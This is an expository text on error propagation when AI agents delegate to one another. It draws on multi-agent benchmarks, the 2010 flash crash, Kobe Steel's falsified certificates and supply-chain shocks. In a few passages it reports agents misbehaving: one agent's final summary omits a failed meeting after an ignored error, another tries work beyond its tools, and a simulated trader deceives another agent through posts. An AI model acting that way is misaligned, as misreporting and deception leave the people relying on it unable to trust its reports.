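*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested protection against faulty agents more directly by inserting mistakes into some agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another's outputs and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. The hierarchy's advantage fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that errors starting at a worker spread much less than errors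 starting at the hub, but the hierarchy offers no protection when the coordinator is wrong.

A strong orchestrator may not make up for weak providers either. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same developer. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers (for Claude, 42% against 37%). The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so any one could be chance, but all three were in the same direction. They suggest that a caller cannot count on review to fix the work of a cheap provider whose card overstates its abilities.

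### Obedient checkers and faulty instructions

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing teams of agents, running each team with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT is a chain of agents that writes code. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends bad answers back for revision. CAMEL pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. The robustness score is the share of tasks a team still solves after the fault, out of those it solved without one.

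Of the faults Jia and colleagues tested, the one they call hallucination is closest to a bad result from a provider. They replaced true facts in an agent's output with plausible false ones, or removed words such as "likely" that signalled doubt. In MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23%. GPT-5, the stronger model, did better because it compared what it received with the original task description, which all of MetaGPT's agents can read. An agent deep in a delegation chain may not have that description.

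The "blind trust" fault combines an instruction for Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally with errors inserted into that agent's reasoning. The judge could correct the answer only by disobeying. DeepSeek-V3 solved 221 of the 313 questions it had originally got right (71%), but GPT-5 solved only 22 of 348 (6%). GPT-5's judge followed the instruction and accepted the faulty reasoning almost every time, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often challenged it.

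The experiment suggests that a capable checker does little good if its instructions tell it not to check. A caller's operator could cause this with a line such as "this provider is certified, so use its results as given". The experiment does not show that callers should prefer disobedient models, because a model that ignores instructions would do harm when the instructions are right. The result also comes from one team with two models that developers have since replaced.

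The system's structure mattered as much as the model. When a plan contained steps that could not be carried out, Table-Critic's cycle of criticism and revision preserved more than 89% of successes, whereas MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Message-delivery faults, such as duplicates and loops, did little damage. MetaGPT filters these with ordinary code, which can recognise a duplicate message but not a wrong summary, and it kept more than 93% of its successes.

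### Failures in the handover

Injected faults are artificial, and the benchmarks so far provide little information about what happens when one agent passes work to another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these handoffs in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* using EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's systems and a few shared ones, such as email. Each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments, so no agent can complete one alone.

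The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 53%. GPT-5.4 completed 42%. These models date from the first half of 2026 and are far stronger than the ones used for MAST, though developers have released better ones since.

Some of the tasks have three stages that must succeed in turn. On operational work, such as handling an IT incident, 77.3% of runs were still correct after the first stage, 61.4% after the second and 24.5% after the third. Of the runs that were correct after the first stage, 79% were still correct after the second, but only 40% of those were still correct after the third, so errors did not build up at a steady rate. The last stage is harder in itself, because an agent has to use earlier results, send messages or schedule a meeting, and pass the remaining work to the right colleague.

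The agent that maintains the company's knowledge base shows how a handover can make a provider look incompetent. It passed its part of the work 64% of the time when the task started with it, but 46% when it received the work from a colleague, and only 34% when the task had started in human resources. The tasks differed, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. But in many failures the colleague had never made the request, had left out the text of the article to publish, or had handed over the work before the necessary records existed. Judging this agent by its results would therefore partly measure the instructions that callers gave it.

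Agents also tried to do work they should have delegated. In one task, Qwen3.5-122B sent the required email and created the calendar event. It then tried to update a knowledge article, though it had no tools to do so, instead of asking the specialist.

Another trace is closer to misreporting. GPT-5.4 had to send an email, schedule a meeting and delegate an update. It used the wrong calendar name and received a clear error message but carried on without correcting it. Its final summary listed the email and the update as done and left out the meeting. Anyone who relied on that summary would have assumed the meeting was arranged. All the agents' advertised roles in EntCollabBench are accurate, so an agent can give a false report of completed work even when its card is correct.

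In Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments that Meiklejohn summarises, agents exchanged the right information but still failed to combine it into a correct answer.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a failure, a caller needs to know which agent to correct or replace. This is hard to determine because, as *MAESTRO* (2026) reports, teams of agents often finish a failed run without an error message, and language models judging the same run can disagree about the cause.

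*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well automated methods can find the source of a failure. It used 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Given the full trace, GPT-5 identified the right agent in 44.6% of cases and the right step in 16.3%. Accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer, since they contain many errors that are only consequences of the first.

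The paper's own method, DuoTrace, shortens the evidence before a language model judges it. It learns what steps look like in successful runs, scores each step of the failed run by how unusual it is, and keeps the most unusual 20% along with the steps directly before and after each. This raised GPT-5's accuracy to 62.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 29.9% for identifying the step. The best combination, DuoTrace with an existing attribution method called CORRECT, reached 72.3% and 50.0%. On the 58 longer and more complex runs, that combination found the right step only 31.0% of the time.

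If a caller always dismissed the agent identified by the best method as the cause of a failure, it would therefore dismiss the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. A provider's honest mistake may be especially hard to find this way because it can look like normal work, as the faulty clause summary does.

The task also assumes that each failure has one responsible agent. If a planner omits one clause from its request and the summariser then misreads another, blaming only one agent would leave the other's error uncorrected.

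### Second opinions from similar models

If finding errors afterwards is unreliable, a caller might instead ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. This helps more when the agents make their mistakes on different tasks.

Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time and each question has two possible answers. If the agents' errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens

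3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions, similar training leads all the agents to the same answer, right or wrong, and that they err independently on the other half. On the first half, asking more agents changes nothing, and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

| Number of agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the answers shared |
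|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 10% |

When agents share errors, five do worse than three independent ones, and adding more agents cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Shared errors also make a single reviewer less effective. A reviewer with a 20% error rate would miss one in five of the provider's mistakes if it were independent, but three in five if it shared half its answers with the provider.

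Three companies' models were wrong together about 76% of the time in predictions collected by Kaddour and colleagues. If the models had the same average error rate but made mistakes independently, this would have happened at most about 60% of the time. Much of the overlap probably comes from the models' shared overconfidence. Agreement might be lower on questions of fact.

There is little evidence about how well the obvious remedy, combining models from different developers, works in teams. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while the debating teams scored 2.0 points higher, a gain the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member. However, 12 of the 13 teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same developer, so the study is a poor test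 of whether equally good models with different weaknesses could correct each other.

Agents can also lose their independence by talking to each other. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised one another's forecasts and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. A caller can avoid this by collecting every answer before any agent sees the others'. To find out whether a second clause summariser is worth paying for, the planner's operator would need to run both summarisers on contracts with known answers and count how often both misread the same clause.

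## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs have acted on one another's signals for far longer than language-model agents have, and exchanges keep precise records of their activity. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones average of 30 large US companies fell almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. It regained most of the sudden part of that loss within about 20 minutes, and no news explained either move. No trader had misreported a skill, so the crash is evidence about a later step in the process, when programs react automatically to a signal as if it carried more information than it does.

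### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The standard account is a joint report published on 30 September 2010 by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of the trading records, quotes much of it.

Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and is traded entirely electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's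 trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell many times a second, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts. They then sold about 2,000 of them in a few minutes, while the price dropped by about 3%. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200 because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

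At 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points in half a second, and an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, which ended with an auction. The price then rose more than 40 points, or about 4%, in three minutes.

By then the selling had spread to shares through arbitrage. Traders bought the falling E-mini and sold its more expensive equivalents, either shares or funds that track the same index. Many share-trading programs also stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms withdrew from the market. Each firm had good reason to check its data before trading again, but together they removed many of the remaining buyers.

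Individual shares therefore kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The declines triggered customers' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, and those sales pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

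### Volume as a misleading signal

Large sellers often tie their sales to trading volume, selling faster when the market is busier, on the assumption that volume shows how much the market can absorb. But volume counts every trade, and a contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the staff report, the first sales raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

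A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that lasting buyers will take 1,000 contracts a minute from the seller without a large price cut. Let m be the number of times each contract changes hands within the minute, counting the original sale. If the seller sells S contracts in one minute, it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + m × S)

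in the next. The table gives the seller's sales for three values of m.

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| Long run | 989 | 1,636 | no limit |

If each contract trades once, sales stay just within what lasting buyers will take. At five trades per contract, sales level off well above that amount, so the price has to fall to attract more buyers. At 12 trades per contract, each contract sold leads to the sale of 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 more a minute later, and sales grow until the seller runs out of contracts. The growth of false claims in a team of agents likewise depends on whether each claim leads to more than one other on average.

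The real program sped up sharply. Over the previous three days, trading in E-mini contracts had averaged about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that pace, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about 2 hours and 20 minutes, but the program finished in about 20 minutes. It sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute, which implies total volume of about 30,000 a minute. Trading had been heavy all day and many others were also selling, so the loop can account for only part of the acceleration.

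Trading volume was a particularly poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because the busiest traders held so few contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash. Yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days studied, and those of slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. Even together, the two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts.

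A registry of AI agents could make a similar mistake if it ranked providers by the number of jobs they had handled. A single request that passed through five agents would count as five jobs, and a caller that retried after every bad result would make a weak provider look popular.

### Displayed orders and false orders

Traders also judge a market's capacity from its displayed orders. Each order is a claim that someone will buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price. This claim is more credible than a skill listed on an agent card, because the trader must honour the order if someone accepts it. Until then, however, the trader can cancel it within milliseconds. At the start of the day, the E-mini had buy orders for more than 100,000 contracts. When trading paused, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained.

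Some displayed orders were never meant to lead to a trade. Exchanges required market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Stub quotes were harmless as long as better quotes existed. When the better quotes disappeared, orders to sell at any price reached the stub quotes, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 earlier that afternoon, briefly traded for a cent. The market makers had followed the wording of the rule without serving its purpose. Similarly, a provider can fill in every required field of an agent card even if the agent is not good at the job.

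Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, went further and placed orders to mislead other traders. His program displayed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders expected heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao could profit from the movement. Placing orders that one intends to cancel is called spoofing and is illegal in US futures markets. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 over trading that included the day of the crash, when his false orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders on display. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

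Navinder Sarao's guilty plea does not establish that he caused the crash. He switched off his trading program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, and prosecutors argued that he contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

### The dispute over causes

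The staff report names the mutual fund's sale as the trigger, but also describes nervous traders, a shortage of buyers and the rapid trading that followed. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

Critics who think the report put too much weight on one seller can make a good argument from its own figures. The program had sold 35,000 contracts when trading paused, so it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising. Heavy selling under the same rule was therefore compatible with a recovery once buyers had returned. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund only placed orders that waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen analysed the fund's own trades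 and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders changed their behaviour by measuring, second by second, how their holdings moved with prices. The relationship was much the same during the fall as on the previous three days, but it changed for slower market makers. High-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse, because they normally traded just ahead of price changes. On the three previous days, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted a displayed buy order, but 55% of such sales just before the price dropped. When a market has few buy orders left, selling this way uses up the remaining ones.

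The finding suggests that testing agents one at a time may not be enough to prevent cascades, because a program can behave exactly as it does on a normal day and still help to cause a crash. The study's records cover only completed trades, so it cannot show who withdrew their buy orders or what effect Sarao's cancelled orders had.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Arbitrage in effect gives a seller of E-minis access to buyers in the share market too. Without it, the seller depends on whoever is left in the futures market, which can be extremely expensive. In the staff report, arbitrage carried the fall into shares. The two accounts could both be right if arbitrage worked at first and then failed as prices became harder to trust. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and a single crash can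 hardly settle the question.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The large sale, the poor measure of capacity and the shortage of committed buyers each made the others more dangerous, so it is hard to say which single change would have prevented the crash.

### Pauses, price bands and 24 August 2015

The five-second pause in the E-mini appeared to work, and regulators soon extended the idea to shares. In May 2010 the chair of the SEC told Congress that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% within five minutes. In December the regulators' ban on stub quotes took effect, requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price, usually 8% for large companies.

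Starting in 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the first trading pauses. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Blocking trades outside the band fixes a weakness of the first rule, which could stop trading only after a share had traded at a bad price.

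Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, found that splitting trade among many venues helped explain extreme price moves, and warned that the reforms had not ruled out another crash with a different trigger. The hardest test of the reforms came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The new system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Prices did not collapse to a cent as they had in 2010, but many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% below its previous close, though the index was never down much more than 5%.

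The pauses probably contributed to the problem. Arbitrageurs normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it contains. With trading in many of those shares stopped or not yet open, they could neither value the fund reliably nor protect themselves by selling the shares, so many stayed away. In 2010 one pause covered the whole E-mini market, whereas in 2015 hundreds of separate pauses stopped trading in some securities while related ones kept trading without the prices needed to value them. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause, partly to avoid repeated pauses.

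### Language-model traders in a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested whether language-model agents could cause or worsen a crash of this kind. They first gave three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position in one stock and a fake headline. All three sold everything, and did the same when shown the false press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

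The researchers then used the decisions they had measured to simulate a market with hundreds of trading agents. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run because all the agents sold their whole positions at about the same time. A second experiment, with no false news, began with a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell increased the loss to 17.3%.

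The simulation included the Limit Up-Limit Down trading pause, but the pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. One possible reason is that the price must stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds before trading pauses, and a single burst of orders may end sooner. Two controls inside the agents removed both the headline crash and the extra losses: an automatic halt that froze orders without waiting for the language model, and a loss limit that the model could not override.

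Few designs seem to have such controls. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading agents and found that none of their papers described a way to halt trading that works without the model. Seven of the agents had public code, and none of those enforced a loss limit outside the model. This may be partly because they are prototypes, since none of the seven releases could place an order. Companies have gone beyond prototypes, and the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

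The simulated crashes depend heavily on the agents acting alike. Every agent held the same stock, read the same headline and reacted as the tested models had. Real accounts hold different investments, use different instructions and may receive news at different times. The experiment shows what would happen if a few hundred agents acted very similarly, but not how often they would.

Other evidence on that question is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites one simulation in which similar prompts led to correlated trades. It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. These results can be compatible, because agents that ignore one another will still sell together if their own information comes from the same headline. The survey found no study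 that had measured such correlation among agents trading in live markets.

It also describes an automated trader that learned to deceive another with social media posts, much as Sarao had with orders. The trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network, and it raised its own profit by about 50% by influencing an agent that traded on public mood.

Automatic halts may also work less well in a real market than in the simulation, where they helped because the agents that stopped would otherwise have been selling. In 2010, many of the share-trading programs that stopped had been providing the buy orders. A halt that cancels all of an agent's orders could make a crash worse if that agent was one of the few still buying, so the halt's designers would need to consider whether the agent usually buys or sells.

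### From a market to a delegation chain

Agents that hand tasks to one another share some of the conditions behind the crash. They react automatically, and many may rely on the same registry entry or underlying model and so share its errors. The comparison is less clear for speed. A high-frequency trader may need to react in under a tenth of a millisecond, while TradingAgents, a well-known academic design, takes more than 240 seconds per decision, according to Wang and Saxena. An agent that slow would still have been processing the first sharp drop when the E-mini paused. But people may take hours or days to review a long piece of work, so even slow agents can act on an error many times before anyone checks it.

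A shared price helped the market recover in 20 minutes. Everyone could see the E-mini falling, and anyone who thought it had become too cheap could make money by buying it. When an agent reviewing a contract summarizes an indemnification clause wrongly, there is no falling price to reveal the mistake and nobody earns anything by finding it, so it might never be corrected.

An exchange can also stop all trading in a contract at once and use its records to cancel trades later. No equivalent exists for a chain of agents that belong to different companies. The planner's operator could stop its own agents and warn everyone it had sent the review to, but it could not stop the recipients' agents and might not know where the recipients had sent the review.

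## Kobe Steel's false certificates and the spread of disruption in supply chains

When a supplier's claim turns out to be false, manufacturers have to trace the material through several companies and decide whether it is safe to leave in place. The planner's operator would face a similar problem after sending out a faulty contract review. Hundreds of companies had to make these checks after October 2017, when Kobe Steel, Japan's third-largest steelmaker, admitted selling metal with false quality certificates. The case is evidence of how far the effects of a false claim can spread and how much checking it then requires. Economists have also measured what happens when a supplier stops delivering, which buyers notice at once.

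### What the certificates misstated

A metal buyer and its supplier agree on a specification that sets values for properties such as strength and dimensions. The supplier tests each product and sends a certificate with the results. In its own investigation report, Kobe Steel (2017) said that staff rewrote results that fell short of the specification and made up results for tests that nobody had done. In one example, they measured one segment of a product instead of the required two and wrote down an estimate for the other. At another site, a new measuring device gave lower readings than the old one, so staff added the difference to the new readings.

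Fortune (2017) reported that Kobe Steel had falsely labelled about 4% of the aluminium and copper products it shipped in the year to August 2017. The mislabelled products included parts and materials for cars, aircraft, trains and semiconductors. By late October, the company had counted 525 customers that had received them. An inquiry by outside lawyers then found another 163, bringing the total to 688, according to the summary Kobe Steel (2018) published in March.

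At first the company thought the practice might go back ten years. The inquiry traced it to the 1970s and found that more than 40 managers had known about it, according to Insurance Journal (2018). In the narrower criminal case, a Tokyo court found that three plants had sent out about 300 false certificates in roughly a year and fined the company ¥100 million (about $900,000), The Japan Times (2019) reported.

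### How the practice survived inspection

The false results began with overstated capability. Under pressure to contribute to profits, plants accepted orders without checking whether their processes could meet the specifications, and Kobe Steel found evidence that some plants did not know what their processes could achieve. When products fell short, a plant could renegotiate, deliver late or change the numbers, and few customers would relax a specification that the plant had already accepted. The operator of an AI agent that advertises an unmeasured skill could end up in much the same position, having accepted a job that the agent cannot do.

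Some plants set internal standards stricter than their customers' so that they would notice a problem before it reached anyone else. But the system blocked any product that failed the internal standard, even if it met the customer's. As customers became more demanding, some products could hardly ever pass, and staff started falsifying the data to get them shipped.

The plants had quality departments, but the people who were supposed to verify the inspections worked in the same department as the inspectors. Employees also moved between manufacturing and quality control during their careers, so a checker might be reviewing a practice they had once taken part in. Staff could also alter test data after a colleague had entered it. The checkers shared the plant's reasons to overlook a bad result, which would not be true of an AI reviewer that only shared the provider's weaknesses.

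Head office judged the plants mainly by their profits and did not audit their quality data. Employees came to treat a lack of complaints as proof that customers were satisfied. An executive who learned of the practice in April 2017 chose to phase out the substandard products gradually, and shipments continued until the end of August.

Kobe Steel uncovered the fraud with a fairly simple check. It had widened its audits after a subsidiary broke Japan's law on industrial standards in 2016, and in August 2017 it began comparing a year of certificates with the original test records. Customers could not have done this alone, because the records were inside the plants. A caller that hires another company's AI agent is in a similar position, since it sees the result but usually not the record of how the agent produced it. The check also depended on honest cooperation, and the company handed the investigation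 to outside lawyers because employees at one plant obstructed it.

### What customers did and what it cost

Kobe Steel began informing customers in September 2017, a month before the public announcement. It sent technical staff to customers' offices with serial numbers and real or estimated test results. Customers were angry, but many agreed to keep buying while they checked their own products, and some temporarily accepted looser specifications.

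Toyota described one of the more thorough checks by a customer. Toyota (2017) took three years of data on the aluminium plates in its cars and calculated their strength and durability from the values furthest outside its specifications. Even plates with those values met legal requirements and Toyota's internal safety standard, and in January Toyota (2018) reported the same for the other materials it used. Because Toyota used the worst values, one calculation also covered every better plate. But the data came from Kobe Steel, which had just admitted to falsifying data, so the conclusion depended on the accuracy of the plants' records.

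Railway companies found parts that fell short of standards. East Japan Railway had bought 2,941 axle boxes for its bullet trains, and about 47 of them (1.6%) fell below the national standard, according to CGTN's *Kobe Steel's scandal involves Japan's iconic bullet train*. Some were 0.4% too weak. The railway saw no danger but planned to replace them and expected Kobe Steel to pay. Central Japan Railway found 310 substandard parts and decided to replace them at the next regular inspection, according to AJOT's *Bad Parts in Bullet Trains Reveal Widening Kobe Steel Crisis*.

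Safety regulators had to consider products several steps further down the chain. In *Kobe Steel Ltd Material* (2018), the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, advised aircraft companies to search their supply chains for the metal. It also recommended that companies with another supplier stop using the metal for the time being, unless they could rule out any effect on safety. EASA did not consider the problem serious enough for a mandatory order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for Kobe Steel's products in American nuclear facilities and concluded in *Information Notice 2018-11, Supplement 1* (2020) that the falsification had not affected them.

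None of these reports describes an accident or a broken part that resulted from the false data. The checks were not finished until March 2019, when Kobe Steel's *Update on Safety Verification* (2019) reported that the products of all 688 customers had either no safety problem or no immediate one. This is reassuring, but less so than an independent test of every product would have been, because an earlier update shows that Kobe Steel made the judgement itself for some customers.

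In early 2018 Kobe Steel expected lost sales, compensation and legal costs of about ¥10 billion ($94 million), 100 times its later fine, according to Bloomberg's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct Cases* (2018). This estimate excludes what customers spent on checks and didn't claim back, which nobody seems to have added up. That total could well be large, because each of the 688 customers had to find the metal in its own products and assess it.

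Yet most customers appear to have stayed. Kobe Steel raised its sales forecast four months after the scandal broke, which Business Standard (2018) took as a sign of their loyalty. Rising steel prices also helped sales, so the forecast is weak evidence. Customers may have stayed because they had few other sources for metal made to their own specifications.

### Safety margins

Engineers normally specify more strength than a part needs. Suppose a part has to withstand a load of 100 and the designer asks for metal that can withstand 125. If the supplier delivers metal that can withstand 120 and certifies it at 125, the certificate is false but the part is still safe. Kobe Steel's staff also falsified results selectively, when their experience suggested that quality would not suffer, so the shortfalls were probably smaller than in a random sample of rejected metal.

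The safety margins protected passengers and drivers by keeping weak parts from breaking. This also let the fraud continue, because customers had nothing to complain about and staff went on believing that the practice was harmless.

A hidden shortfall also uses up a margin that other people may be counting on. If the metal supplier, the parts maker and the maintenance crew each secretly lose 10% of the part's strength, it can withstand only

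125 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 91,

which is less than it needs, although no single shortfall would have been dangerous.

Some work by AI agents has a margin of this kind. A sales forecast that is 0.4% too high does little harm, and a manufacturer can hold spare stock in case it is 10% too low. But no sensible reserve would cover the tenfold error of the forecasting agent that read 10,500 as 105,000, and a clause summary that names the wrong party has no margin at all. Language models also do not limit their errors to cases that an experienced employee considers harmless. The Kobe Steel case is therefore a poor guide to how much damage false claims by agents would do, but better evidence of how long false claims can last when buyers rely on certificates and nothing visibly goes wrong.

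### When a supplier stops delivering

A manufacturer can often use a part that is slightly too weak, but it can't assemble a product with a part missing. Economists can measure the effect of missing parts by studying natural disasters, because a hurricane or earthquake stops some suppliers for reasons unrelated to their customers' business.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) did this for listed US companies in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*. US accounting rules require a company to disclose customers that account for more than 10% of its sales, so the researchers could identify important supply links. They compared sales growth at companies with and without a supplier in a disaster area, controlling for disasters that hit the customer itself. A disaster at one supplier reduced the customer's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points. They estimated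 that each dollar of sales the supplier lost cost its customers about $2.40.

Nearly all of the effect came from suppliers that were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat put a supplier in this group if it made differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. When a disaster hit a supplier of standard goods, customers lost little, presumably because they bought elsewhere. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, since a company that can't finish its product needs fewer of the other parts.

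The method covers only large, publicly reported links, so it cannot show what happens further along a chain. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2021) traces longer chains after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan, using a credit-reporting agency's records of who bought from whom across a large share of Japanese firms. Outside the disaster area, firms with a supplier inside it grew about 3 to 4 percentage points more slowly over the following year than comparable firms without one. Firms that had lost a customer to the disaster suffered almost as much, and firms two or more links away were also affected, but less.

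The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can switch inputs, whereas the differences between firms come directly from the data.

Both studies measure failures that everyone could see. Customers knew within days that a factory had stopped and could start looking for a replacement, but they still lost sales. A caller that receives a wrong result from an AI agent may not know that anything has failed. However, most agents are easier to replace than a maker of patented components, as long as another agent offers the same skill and the caller has not built its work around one provider's data or format.

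### Widely used suppliers

In a large economy, such losses would largely cancel out if each firm's output varied independently, because some firms would have a bad year while others had a good one. If each firm's output had a standard deviation of 10%, the average output of n firms would have a standard deviation of 10% / √n, which is 1% for 100 firms and 0.1% for 10,000.

Now suppose that all the firms also buy from one supplier, whose output varies by 10% as well, and that each firm loses 0.3% of its output for every 1% the supplier loses. The supplier alone then makes the average vary by 3%. The two sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

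| Number of firms | Independent firms | Firms with one shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Adding firms almost eliminates the independent variation but has no effect on the part that comes from the shared supplier.

In real economies, some suppliers are used far more widely than others. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) proved that shocks average out more slowly the more unequal the suppliers' importance is. A sector's importance depends on its customers and on their customers, so a sector that sells to a few major suppliers can matter more than one that sells to many minor ones.

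"The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations" estimates from US data on trade between industries that variation in total output falls no faster than n^−0.15, where n is the number of sectors. If sectors were independent, having 100 times as many would cut the variation to a tenth. Under the estimate, it would fall by about half at most, because 100^−0.15 ≈ 0.5. The estimate extrapolates from a few hundred sectors, so it describes the structure of the US economy better than it predicts the effect of adding many more.

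Acemoglu and colleagues open with the head of Ford asking Congress in November 2008 to rescue Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler. About 80% of Ford's suppliers also sold to those companies. If their collapse had put the suppliers out of business, Ford might have been unable to build cars.

Among AI agents, the equivalent of a shared supplier is often a language model. If a registry lists 100 clause summarisers from 100 companies, and 80 of the summarisers run on the same model, a bad update to that model could damage all 80 at once. The contract planner might overestimate how many alternatives it has, because an agent card doesn't have to name the underlying model and a caller may have no other way to identify it.

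### A threshold in production

Firms usually protect themselves against a missing input by having backup suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models how well this works in long supply chains. In the model, no firm is important enough to disrupt the economy alone. Each firm needs all of several made-to-order inputs to produce, and has a few possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with probability x, and can fail because of a strike, a delayed shipment or a misunderstanding about the order.

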